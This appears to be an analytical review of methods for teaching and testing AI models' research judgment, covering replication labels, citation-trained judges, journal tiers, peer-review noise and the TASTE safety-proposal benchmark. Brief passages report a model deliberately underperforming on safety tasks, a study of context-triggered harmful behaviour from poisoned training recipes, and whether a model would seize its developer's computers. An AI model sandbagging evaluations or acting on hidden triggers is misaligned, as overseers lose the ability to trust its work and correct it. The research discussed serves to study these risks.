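SCORE produced replication labels for 274 claims from 164 papers in about seven years, or roughly 39 claims a year. The article reporting them has 292 authors. If each had spent only a month on the project, the total would be 24 person-years, or about 11 labels per person-year. The oldest papers came out 17 years before their labels did.

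Replication labels remain scarce even when other projects are included. The older replications used to train Synthetic Markets provide 313 results, the health project 41 and the Hong Kong markets 28. With SCORE's 274, that makes 656 labels between 2014, when the first of these projects published its results, and 2026, or about 55 a year. Other replication projects exist, but even at twice that rate, collecting 10,000 labels, the number of market questions used to train some forecasters of world events, would take about 90 years.

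The cheapest way to get more labels may be to replicate findings with existing data. SCORE did this for 146 of its 274 claims, and these replications succeeded about as often as those that used new data. AI agents could take over some of the work. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) have already used language models to reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. That only checks the original analysis, though. To produce replication labels, an agent would also have to find a second dataset that tests the same claim.

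## Citations and publication decisions as labels

Replication labels are scarce, but almost every paper has a citation count, and most were accepted by a journal or conference. Developers can download millions of these labels at almost no cost. The labels also provide information about strategic taste that replications don't, because researchers seldom build on work they find pointless, however reliable it is.

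Citations and publication decisions are proxies for the value of research, so a model trained on them may learn what the research community rewards without learning which research is worth doing.

### A judge trained on citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, by a team led by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a method called *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. The team first trains a "judge" to predict which of two papers has more citations, then uses it to reward a second model, which proposes ideas.

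The labels come from pairs of papers drawn from 2.1 million preprints from 2024 or earlier. Both papers in a pair are from the same subfield and roughly the same date, because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite more than others. A pair qualified only if the papers differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. For example, papers with 30 and 20 citations qualify, but papers with 100 and 75 don't. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

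The judge reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning and picks one paper. It receives a reward of 1 if that paper has more citations and 0 otherwise.

The main test uses 1,000 other pairs with wider gaps. The citation counts in each pair differ by at least 32 and by at least half the higher count. The table shows how often the largest Qwen3 judge picked the right paper in both orders of presentation, before and after training.

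| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Papers from September–December 2025 only | 194 | 69.6% | 81.4% |
| Main test, after training on computer science only | 1,000 | 69.7% | 76.4% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Attention in news and social media | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
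| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with no special training for this task, scored 81.6% on the main test. The judge's lead is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck. GPT-5.4 was ahead in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%, and the judge made up the difference in maths and physics. The paper reports no GPT-5.4 score for the 2025 papers, so it is unclear whether the lead would hold for newer work. Still, the judge is a much smaller model, and it about matched one of the strongest models of early 2026.

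Training helped the judge about as much on the papers in the third row as on the others. Qwen3 came out before September 2025, so those papers can't have been in its original training data, and the judge's results can't come only from memorizing which papers became famous.

Some of what the judge learned applies across fields. Training on computer science alone raised its accuracy in physics from 64% to 71%, though training on all fields raised it to 81%. An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored about 82% overall with either training set. The gain on biology preprints is weak evidence because it amounted to only nine pairs.

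A more serious problem is that the judge reads abstracts, which usually report results. The 83% therefore probably overstates how well the judge would choose among proposals. The developers could test this by removing the results from the abstracts, as Wen and colleagues did with their summaries of machine-learning ideas.

### Why TastyBench found almost no skill

*TastyBench* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its researchers took 38 papers, published between January and March 2024, about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. They ranked these by *citation velocity*, the rate at which each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the ideas in pairs, and the researchers turned these choices into a ranking.

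All three models did badly. It made no difference whether the prompt asked which project a researcher should pursue or which would gain citations faster. Longer summaries of the methods, available for 25 of the papers, hardly helped.

Much of the conflict comes from how far apart the compared papers are in citations. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of citations, and both follow a bell curve, the model will pick the more cited paper in 58% of pairs that are half a standard deviation apart and in 79% of pairs that are two standard deviations apart. The citation judge's test contains only pairs with wide gaps, while a ranking of 38 papers also depends on near ties.

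*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that keeps the near ties, supports this explanation. It collects 98,000 recent AI papers and sets seven forecasting tasks, such as predicting who will work together, which topics will grow and how many citations a paper will get in its first year. The best citation forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the real counts. A forecaster with that correlation would order about 68% of all pairs correctly, well short of 83%, even though it had information about each paper's authors and references that the judge lacked.

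The 38 papers in *TastyBench* also cover a narrow range. They share a topic, and each had at least 20 citations, so the sample excludes papers that were rarely cited. If a model's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with citations among all papers, the correlation falls to about 0.28 in a sample where citations are half as spread out. With 38 papers, the margin of error is about 0.3, so a correlation of 0.28 wouldn't be clearly different from zero.

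Finally, the ideas contained no results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 0.525 when it read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss results. That is about as good as the best forecasts in *PreScience*, and it suggests that results in the abstracts also helped the citation judge.

The researchers concluded that these models don't have superhuman research taste. That is probably right, but they didn't test any humans. The experts who compared machine-learning ideas for Wen and colleagues did no better than chance, so people might have done just as badly here.

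### What else citations reflect

Papers on popular topics get more citations because more people write about those topics. Pairing papers from the same subfield removes only part of this effect, since one subfield can contain both popular and neglected topics. Training still improved both Qwen3 citation judges by between 8 and 12 points on 245 pairs with similar titles and abstracts, so differences in topic can't explain all of what they learned.

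However, the judge may have learned a lot about popularity. It was at least as good at predicting attention in the news and on social media as at predicting citations, although the wide gaps in that test also helped. In one example, it chose a reinforcement learning algorithm over a method for generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation algorithms stay relevant for longer than data pipelines. The algorithm did get more citations, but this reasoning is about how many people might use that kind of method, and it would have been the same if the algorithm had worked badly.

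The judge could also use fame as a shortcut. It never sees the authors' names, but it might recognise a well-known group's style or subject. The developers tested this with 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same three months. Training helped by a similar amount on these pairs. The two papers could still have different co-authors, so this test doesn't remove every effect of reputation.

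Ajith and colleagues measured the effect of fame more directly by giving a forecaster different kinds of information about each paper.

| Information given to the forecaster | Rank correlation with first-year citations |
|---|---|
| Only numbers about authors and references, such as earlier citations | 0.37 |
| Only the title and abstract | 0.46 |
| Title and abstract, plus the text of references and the authors' earlier papers | 0.50 |
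| All of the above | 0.51 |

An author's record predicts citations fairly well on its own but adds almost nothing once the forecaster has the paper's text. Perhaps well-known researchers choose subjects that attract citations whoever writes about them, or the forecaster can already identify them from their earlier papers.

Late recognition is harder to correct for. The developers of the citation judge define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they had to use the counts available in December 2025, when the newest training papers were about a year old. Early citations are therefore a surrogate outcome for lasting influence. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A model trained on citations from the first thirty years would have learned to rate his paper poorly.

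Such cases may be rare, but part of the value of good taste is seeing what other people have missed. A developer could measure how common they are by taking pairs of papers from 2005 and checking how often the one with more citations after two years had fewer after twenty. If the order often changed, the developer could train on the later counts, but would have to use much older research.

### Journals as labels in eight social sciences

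Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, label each study by the journal that published it. They argue that citations build up slowly and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, while a publication decision records the judgment of editors and reviewers.

In each of eight fields, experts sorted journals into four tiers: exceptional, strong, fair and limited. A language model condensed every article into a pitch of 120–150 words that left out the article's results, authors and journal. Other models then had to name the journal's tier from the pitch alone. Random guessing would score 25%.

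After fine-tuning on a few thousand pitches per field, the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). All the test articles came out after June 2025. Training three small models in all eight fields cost about $80 and used 72 GPU-hours.

In management, Gong and colleagues also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 early-career researchers and 11 of the strongest general models.

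| Who or what judged the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 11 general models, on average | 31.1% |
| One expert, on average | 36.2% |
| Best of the 11 general models | 38.8% |
| Small model trained to reason with reinforcement learning | 40.3% |
| Early-career researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The experts' figure covers only the 89 pitches on which their vote wasn't tied, while the model judged all 120. Each pitch also had only about three expert votes. Even so, the 17.6-point gap is larger than chance would normally produce.

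The gap is weaker evidence about the ability to choose between ideas than it seems, because the task also tests whether a judge knows where the field draws the lines between tiers. Six of the 11 general models never put a pitch in the lowest tier. When models only had to pick the better of two pitches, GPT-5.2 was right 78.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 76.0% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.3% after. Even without fine-tuning, the models could evidently tell fairly well which pitches were better. The experts also agreed moderately on the order of the pitches, but hardly at all on the exact tiers.

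Reinforcement learning did worse than fine-tuning here. Wen and colleagues also found that writing out reasoning made predictions worse, but the citation judge learned well while writing out its reasoning. The difference may come from training details.

### Recognising the journal

A fine-tuned model could score well by recognising journals. Each journal has its usual subjects, theories and phrases, and a model that identifies a pitch as typical of one journal can answer with that journal's tier. This may be easier with some of the lists, such as the sociology list, which includes tourism journals, and the public administration list, which includes accounting journals.

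Gong and colleagues reply that general models without fine-tuning score close to chance, although their training data probably included a lot about which journals are prestigious. They argue that these models would do better if surface clues were enough. But unlike the fine-tuned models, they haven't been trained on thousands of examples linking a journal's typical pitches to one of the four tiers. When the researchers put lists of journals in the prompt, the general models did start matching pitches to journals by style and topic, though they still scored well below the fine-tuned ones.

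The best available evidence comes from testing the management models in the other seven fields, where the journals were mostly new to them. Average accuracy fell to 37.9% for GPT-4.1, which kept roughly two fifths of its advantage over guessing, and to 32.4% for the smallest model, which kept roughly one fifth. This suggests that much of what the models had learned was specific to management or its journals. The fields may also value different things, so a cleaner test would train on some management journals and test on others.

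Smaller models may also depend more on wording. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to two or three sentences, GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%.

Publication labels also go out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on new articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, probably because the best journals had become more selective. Its training set was also a quarter smaller, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

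### When two committees review the same paper

A conference can test how much its decisions depend on luck by having two committees review the same papers, whereas nobody can rerun twenty years of citations. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran this test in 2021 on a random tenth of its submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%.

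Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. They agreed even less on which papers were best. One highlighted 29 papers and the other highlighted 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

These figures show how noisy the labels would be if a developer paired each accepted paper with a rejected one and labeled the accepted one as better. The other committee accepted 49.4% of the accepted papers and 14.9% of the rejected ones. If its decisions on the two papers in a pair are independent, it would agree with the label for 42% of pairs and reverse it for 8%. It would accept or reject both papers in the other 50%, so its decisions would give those pairs no label.

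Reviewers' scores contain more information than a yes or no, but they are noisy. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If this correlation comes entirely from the papers' quality, a perfect judge of quality would have a correlation of √0.586, or 0.77, with one committee's scores, and would order only about 78% of random pairs as that committee did. The citation judge scored 88.5% on pairs from ICLR because its developers had chosen easy ones. They used only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by score, after removing those on which reviewers disagreed most or felt least confident.

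Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. In 2014 they had run an earlier version of the experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%). Seven years later, they checked how many citations the 2014 submissions had received.

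Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range probably contributed to the low correlation, as it did in *TastyBench*. Conference decisions should be more useful for teaching a model which ideas to drop than which of several good ideas is best.

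### Training a model to propose popular ideas

Wrong labels can do more harm once a model learns to write ideas that score well. In the second stage of reinforcement learning from community feedback, a generator reads a highly cited paper and writes eight follow-up ideas, each as a title and abstract. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea that beats five others earns 5/7, or about 0.71. Training then reinforces whatever led the generator to write the winning ideas.

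After training on 4,000 papers from January to July 2025, the larger of two generators proposed ideas for 200 other papers from the same months. Its ideas beat those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time for papers from later in the year.

Those verdicts came from a majority vote of three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. No humans judged the ideas, and nobody carried them out. Like the judge during training, the three models predicted which of two papers would have more citations. The result therefore shows that the generator learned to write abstracts that language models expect to be popular.

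Most of that improvement didn't depend on citation labels. When the developers used an untrained model as the judge, the generator still won 73.0% of comparisons. Citation training added 8.5 points, or 12.5 for the later papers. The generator may have learned mainly to write in a way that language models rate highly.

The developers defend the three-model vote by noting that it was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers. But training may have pushed the generator towards ideas that the judge overrates, as happened in the study by Lin and colleagues, and other language models may overrate them too. Researchers could check this by carrying out a random sample of ideas generated before and after training, without knowing which were which.

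### Training a model to match later papers

In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write research proposals without using a judge of popularity. They give the model a research question and up to five earlier papers. Software then finds the ten machine-learning papers published after the cutoff that are most similar to the model's proposal. A language model rates how well each paper matches the proposal, and the highest rating is the *Future Alignment Score*.

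For training, Wang and colleagues reconstructed 2,823 proposals from papers published in 2024, along with step-by-step reasoning that might have led to them. Fine-tuning on these raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on 2025 papers from 63.0 to 69.7.

This study has better evidence of quality than the one on citations, because people judged some of the proposals. Graduate students with reviewing experience compared 60 of them with proposals reconstructed from real papers. The model's proposals won 25 comparisons, lost 25 and tied 10. The students also preferred them to proposals from the model before fine-tuning. A coding agent then carried out two high-scoring proposals with a little human help, and one of them improved accuracy on a maths benchmark by 4.17%. But we can't tell from two hand-picked proposals how often the model's ideas work.

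The research question also reveals much of the answer. The untrained model scored 62.6 when given only the question, almost the same as when it was also given the earlier papers. Because the question comes from a published paper, as in *Replica*, the model practises tactical taste more than strategic taste.

The score also favours mainstream work, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Like *IdeaTaste*, it penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, and a proposal that matches a useless paper gets a high score.

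### Circling the same ideas

Even without such rewards, models tend to repeat themselves. Ajith and colleagues simulated a year of AI research in which software chose teams of authors and the papers they would build on, and GPT-5 wrote the new titles and abstracts. Later papers in the simulation could build on these new ones.

The synthetic papers were less varied than real papers from the same months. They also became less novel over the year compared with all earlier papers, including synthetic ones. Their novelty hardly fell compared only with papers from before the simulation, so GPT-5 was increasingly repeating its own ideas. The simulated teams and their reading were more varied than real ones, which suggests that the lack of variety came from how GPT-5 turned them into ideas.

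Rewarding expected popularity would probably make this worse, because a generator can win every comparison by proposing variations on one popular kind of idea. Qwen3-30B's proposals became less varied in much the same way when Si and colleagues rewarded real experimental results. A developer could give extra reward for unusual proposals, as Lin and colleagues did, but a judge trained on citations may give the most unusual ones lower scores.

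If many labs chose projects this way, the labels would also change. Researchers and AI agents would write more papers of the kind the judge rates highly, and those papers would cite one another. Developers would then train the next judge partly on labels that the first one had influenced. They can avoid this by keeping a set of labels from before such judges came into use, but those labels will become less relevant as the field changes.

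## Expert agreement as the label in AI safety research

Some AI safety research concerns systems that don't exist yet. If a team proposes a way to keep an AI honest once it is smarter than the people checking it, nobody can run the decisive experiment today. If the method later fails in real use, researchers may find out too late for the result to help. Questions about current models can be just as hard to settle. For example, to test a method for detecting deception, researchers need to know what the model believed and intended, which no instrument can measure.

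Other safety work produces a number that anyone can check. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) gives examples such as resistance to jailbreaks and auditing games, in which researchers look for a problem deliberately planted in a model. But people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, and it is much harder to score whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

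When no outcome is available, researchers rely on one another's judgment. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) argue in *TASTE* that human judgment has to serve as ground truth for the hardest tasks. They look for cases where people agree, because people often disagree.

Expert agreement can show whether a model could stand in for a colleague who reads proposals and gives feedback, but not whether that colleague is right. If two experts agree on 77% of pairs, exactly one of them is right on each of the other 23%, so their average accuracy can't exceed 88.5%. It could be as low as 11.5% if they are both wrong whenever they agree. That extreme is unlikely, but experts with similar training may well share some mistakes. The experts Wen and colleagues recruited did no better than chance at predicting which machine-learning idea would win, so experience alone doesn't guarantee accurate predictions.

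### How TASTE collected its labels

TASTE is a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that professional researchers had pitched to a four-month fellowship programme. Opus 4.6 inferred the questions that might have prompted them, such as why defences against malicious instructions do well in tests but fail in real use. It then wrote 80 new proposals for each question, and several rounds of filtering, mostly by language models, cut each set to three.

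One filter favoured proposals that resembled the human ones. Baig and colleagues thought this raised the quality but made the proposals less novel. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of whether a model can recognise a good idea that looks nothing like existing work.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals. A score of 1 meant a typical language-model idea, and 5 meant an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. Four people read each set of three proposals and scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They spent about ten minutes per proposal in total.

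Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people outside that researcher's discussion. Agreement was 53% before the discussions, barely above chance. Afterwards it was 68%, counting only preferences that the researcher held with "strong" confidence.

Most of this rise comes from dropping uncertain preferences. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 49% after the discussions, slightly lower than before. Among strongly confident preferences, which made up less than a fifth of the comparisons, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but this could be chance with so few cases.

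The best evidence that discussion helps comes from proposals that answered different questions and had scores at least two points apart. For these, strong-confidence agreement rose from 59% to 79% after discussion. Discussion may have helped people notice when they had good reason to be confident. Averaging two partners' original scores didn't raise agreement, so the benefit probably doesn't come only from combining two opinions.

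Low agreement can also hide real differences. In a separate comparison without discussions, researchers preferred the model's proposals to human ones about half the time. But they agreed with one another only about half the time, so the result is weak evidence about which proposals were better.

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. About a third came from misreading, confusing text or not knowing earlier work, which a conversation can often fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Experiments might eventually settle some of these. A further 21% came from weighting importance, tractability and novelty differently, and no experiment can show which weights are right.

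### What the filter leaves out

A pair entered the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final 92 pairs contain 50 proposals. Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the labels, and one of those three supplied 38.

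The filter removes a lot of noise, but it also removes close calls. A lab that has already rejected its weak proposals mostly has close calls left, so a good score on TASTE wouldn't show that a model can choose well among them. The filter may also be more likely to remove unusual proposals, if a partner's objections leave a researcher less sure of them. Some disputes remain after filtering, including 16 pairs where most of the comparisons with other researchers contradicted the label.

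### Where the 77% comes from

Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would match the labels on 77% of pairs. For the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, the team could check this directly, because researchers in the other discussion group had scored both. For the other 74, often nobody in another discussion group had scored both, so they took one score for each proposal, chosen at random from people who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, and checked which proposal scored higher. They excluded seven pairs that produced only ties.

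This is like having two people each score a different proposal, then choosing the proposal with the higher score. If one person marks more harshly, the better proposal can lose, so Baig and colleagues think 77% is a slight underestimate. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The estimate also depends on which pairs the limit of ten appearances removed. Making most of those removals at random gave figures between 70% and 82%. Removing every pair that includes any of the four most common proposals leaves 52 pairs and lowers the human figure to about 70%.

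A model could score higher than 77%. If researchers make independent mistakes at the same rate, 77% agreement between them means that each matches their shared judgment about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). A model that had learned the shared judgment perfectly would therefore score about 87%.

### Models close to guessing

Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, with 60%. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 59%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If all 19 models guessed at random, the best would reach 60% about half the time, so the top score alone is weak evidence of skill. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

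Newer models weren't clearly better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%.

The gap between models (60%) and researchers (77%) is also uncertain. On the 52 pairs without the most common proposals, models scored 62% and researchers 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had also discussed the proposals, while the models judged alone. Before discussion, even strongly confident researchers who scored two proposals two points apart matched other people's scores on only 59% of pairs from different questions. So models trail researchers who have talked to a colleague, but may not trail those working alone.

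Both leading models did much better when the two proposals answered different questions.

| Judge | Different questions (74 pairs) | Same question (18 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, questions shown | 69% | 31% |
| Fable 5, questions hidden | 61% | 47% |
| Kimi K3, questions shown | 66% | 33% |
| Kimi K3, questions hidden | 65% | 53% |
| Other researchers (estimate) | 76% | 82% |

The instructions told both people and models to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question. The models often didn't follow this instruction. When both proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations rested mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on same-question pairs by an average of 17 points across five models. But the two leading models still reached only about 50%, so hiding the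 question reduced this error without showing that the models had much skill at judging ideas. Pairs from different questions may also be easier for a model that has learned which topics safety researchers value, although the researchers themselves didn't find them easier.

Another part of the problem seems to be how models weigh different qualities. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable or more novel. The models' preferences closely followed their own ratings of importance, which barely matched the researchers' choices. Their ratings of novelty matched those choices much better (correlations of 0.36 to 0.51) but hardly affected their preferences. A model that picked the proposal it rated more novel might therefore have scored higher, though this would need testing on new pairs.

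Some models did better when shown examples of the researchers' past scores and comments. Kimi K3 reached 66% with both examples and instructions. However, the models often drew crude rules from the examples, such as that a certain researcher dislikes projects that rely on synthetic data. These rules can help when one person supplied two fifths of the labels, but they aren't the general judgment a lab would want.

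Models may do better on other kinds of proposals. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a human panel on scientific proposals for 20 research questions. GPT-4.1, the best AI judge at ranking, had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.42 with the panel, compared with 0.57 for individual human reviewers. Ignoring ties, this means GPT-4.1 ordered about 71% of pairs the way the panel did, and individual reviewers about 79%.

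Nobody seems to have published TASTE scores for models released after July 2026. The August results may be out of date, since Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best models' efficiency in using computing time for experiments, relative to human experts, had doubled about every three months since December 2025, though TASTE showed no such trend. A low score could also be deliberate, because OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra underperforming on purpose in safety research tasks, as frmsaul notes.

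### Finding a paper's hidden experiments

Published safety papers provide another kind of expert judgment, because their authors had to decide which experiments would convince other researchers. In a test from July 2026, a model reads a paper's main finding and proposes follow-up experiments without seeing the ones in the paper. The label is the authors' choice of experiments.

The test used four papers and seven models. Each model proposed up to 64 experiments per paper, in four separate runs. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the seven models, judged whether a proposal matched a hidden experiment. To match, a proposal had to vary the same thing as the hidden experiment and measure something comparable, but it didn't have to predict the right result.

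| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | Best single model, average of four runs | All models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model values from a written specification | 8 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their answers | 12 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Making models safer through their initial training data | 9 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts | 7 | 2.0 | 2 |

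The combined scores are generous because they pool up to 1,792 proposals per paper, from seven models with four runs of 64 proposals each. Bad proposals aren't penalized, so the test measures whether a model can think of an experiment more than whether it would choose that experiment. When each model could make only four proposals, none found more than about three hidden claims on any paper.

Fable 5 found about half of the ordinary follow-ups, such as controls and tests on other data, but only a quarter of the experiments on why an effect occurs. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat it on every paper. These comparisons are rough because the margin of error for a model on one paper was often one or two claims.

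A reader objected to how the test checked for memorisation. The designer had shown each model the shortened papers and asked whether it recognised them. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 reported remembering the paper on initial training data, so the designer left both models out of its combined score. But Haiku 4.5 came out two months before that paper, so its answer was almost certainly false.

In reply, the designer asked the models to name each paper's authors from its title alone. No model could name any of the disputed paper's six authors. Correct guesses for the other papers were either common surnames or members of a team known for earlier work on the same subject. The designer and the reader both concluded that memorisation probably hadn't affected the results. The reader suggested asking models to recall a paper's contents instead, and comparing their answers with guesses from a model too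 old to have read it. The reader was more worried about the small number of papers and runs, and about whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability.

### Is a different experiment a mistake?

The paper with the lowest score shows why it is hard to treat the authors' choices as the right answer. Its main finding was that models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes seemed safe on ordinary questions but gave harmful answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea. Five of the seven hidden claims were about inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it later. None of the evaluated models made this connection.

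GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each proposed an experiment that counted as a miss but might have made a good addition to the paper. GPT-5.5 suggested making the fish recipes safe and the other recipes poisonous, to see whether the effect depended on fish. Sonnet 4.6 suggested giving the model to people who didn't know about the training data, to see whether they could discover what triggered the effect.

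Some experiments in a paper are necessary to support its main claim, while the authors ran others because they found them interesting. If a paper claims that training on insecure code makes a model misbehave, it needs a second model trained on secure code as a control, and an AI being tested that never proposes this control has made a mistake. Extending the work to inoculation prompting was a good choice, but other directions would also have been good. A fairer test would score only the necessary experiments. It could also give the shortened papers to other safety researchers. If they too found only two of the seven claims, the models' low score would be weak evidence of poor taste.

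Models can also consistently choose different research directions from humans. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had models choose between possible next steps for a project, one of which came from the project's researchers. They separated consistent preferences for a different direction from unstable choices. Many of the consistent differences persisted when they changed the prompt or controlled for how similar the options were, and different models shared some of them. Models therefore seem to have research preferences of their own, though they could all be wrong in the same way, as experts can.

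*IdeaTaste* gives some evidence that unusual choices are often worse. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, they gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that the human researchers hadn't simply overlooked good directions. But the experts were judging how likely the ideas were to succeed, and may undervalue unfamiliar ones. To check whether they do, somebody would have to carry out a random sample of the ideas that nobody pursued.

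### Learning one researcher's taste

If researchers disagree because they value different things, a model could learn each person's taste separately. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this with seven quantum algorithms researchers. Each compared 25 pairs of proposals. The system learned from 15 of these comparisons and predicted the other 10.

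A language model first scores every proposal from 0 to 3 on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. These scores are the same for everyone. The system then adds up the differences between two proposals, with a weight for each criterion:

preference for A over B = Σ weight × (A's score − B's score)

Suppose A scores 3 for novelty and 1 for generality, and B scores the reverse, so A is 2 points higher on novelty and 2 points lower on generality. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 2 and generality a weight of 1 has a preference of 2 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 2 and chooses A. A researcher with the opposite weights has a preference of −2 and chooses B. The system starts with weights meant to represent researchers in general and adjusts them to fit each person's 15 comparisons. It can also add rules for particular kinds of proposals, but only if they correct some of its mistakes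 on those comparisons without creating new ones.

The "hindsight" in the title is information that came out after the proposal stage. It includes the finished paper's methods and findings, later citations, whether other researchers reused the method, and votes on SciRate, a website where physicists recommend papers. During training, a teacher model uses this information to identify why the system misjudged a proposal, then rewrites the scoring instructions. For example, it might reserve the top novelty score for entirely new methods and give a lower score to new combinations of known methods. A filter rejects any instruction that reveals how a particular project turned out. The system scores new proposals without hindsight.

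This use of late answers is interesting because it improves the reasons for a judgment as well as the judgment itself. However, three language models, given the later evidence, chose the reference answers for researchers in general by vote, so the "hindsight" mixes real results with popularity, both as interpreted by language models. Fan and colleagues also reconstructed the proposals from published papers, some well known, so the model's training data may already have included the outcomes.

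The results don't show that learning individual tastes helped much. The system scored 0.693 on a version of swap consistency that gives more weight to choices the researchers were confident about, while the best competing method scored 0.642. But the system already scored 0.680 before seeing any feedback from the individual researcher. That improvement of 0.013 amounts to about one of the 70 test pairs. Leaving out the hindsight training lowered the final score to 0.670, also a very small difference.

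Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and made opposite choices on five, so no single set of labels could have matched both people's choices, however carefully it was filtered. Before personal feedback, the system didn't predict both people's choices correctly on any of these five pairs, and afterwards it did on three. Over all ten pairs, its correct predictions rose from four to eight for one researcher but fell from seven to six for the other, a difference that the average hides.

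Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers from several fields explore proposals with the system, and compared its recommendations with those from an ordinary prompt that contained the same history of each person's choices. When the two recommended different proposals and the researcher showed more interest in one, that proposal came from the system 68% of the time. Interest meant opening, editing or adopting a proposal, so nobody yet knows whether the system led these researchers to better projects or just to ones they already liked.

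## Whether learned judgment carries over to alignment research

A model trained on experts' preferences can learn the experts' mistakes, and much of alignment research has no results that could correct them. A lab could instead train a model's judgment on research with results people can check, then rely on that judgment where they can't. This assumes that good judgment is partly a general skill, so that a model trained to spot weak experiments on training speed will also spot weak experiments on deception.

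Some evidence suggests that learned judgment can carry over to new settings. Records from other experimental setups helped a model rank new experiments, and a judge trained on computer science citations also improved in physics. But researchers could confirm this only because they had answers in the new settings too, and for some alignment questions nobody will have answers to check against.

### Which questions will get an answer

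| Question | What would answer it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Does this training method make a model flatter users less? | A benchmark | Hours or days |
| Will a lie detector that works on today's models work on much more capable ones? | The same test on later models | A year or two |
| Will a model seize control of its developer's computers if it can? | Its behaviour when it really has the chance | No usable answer |

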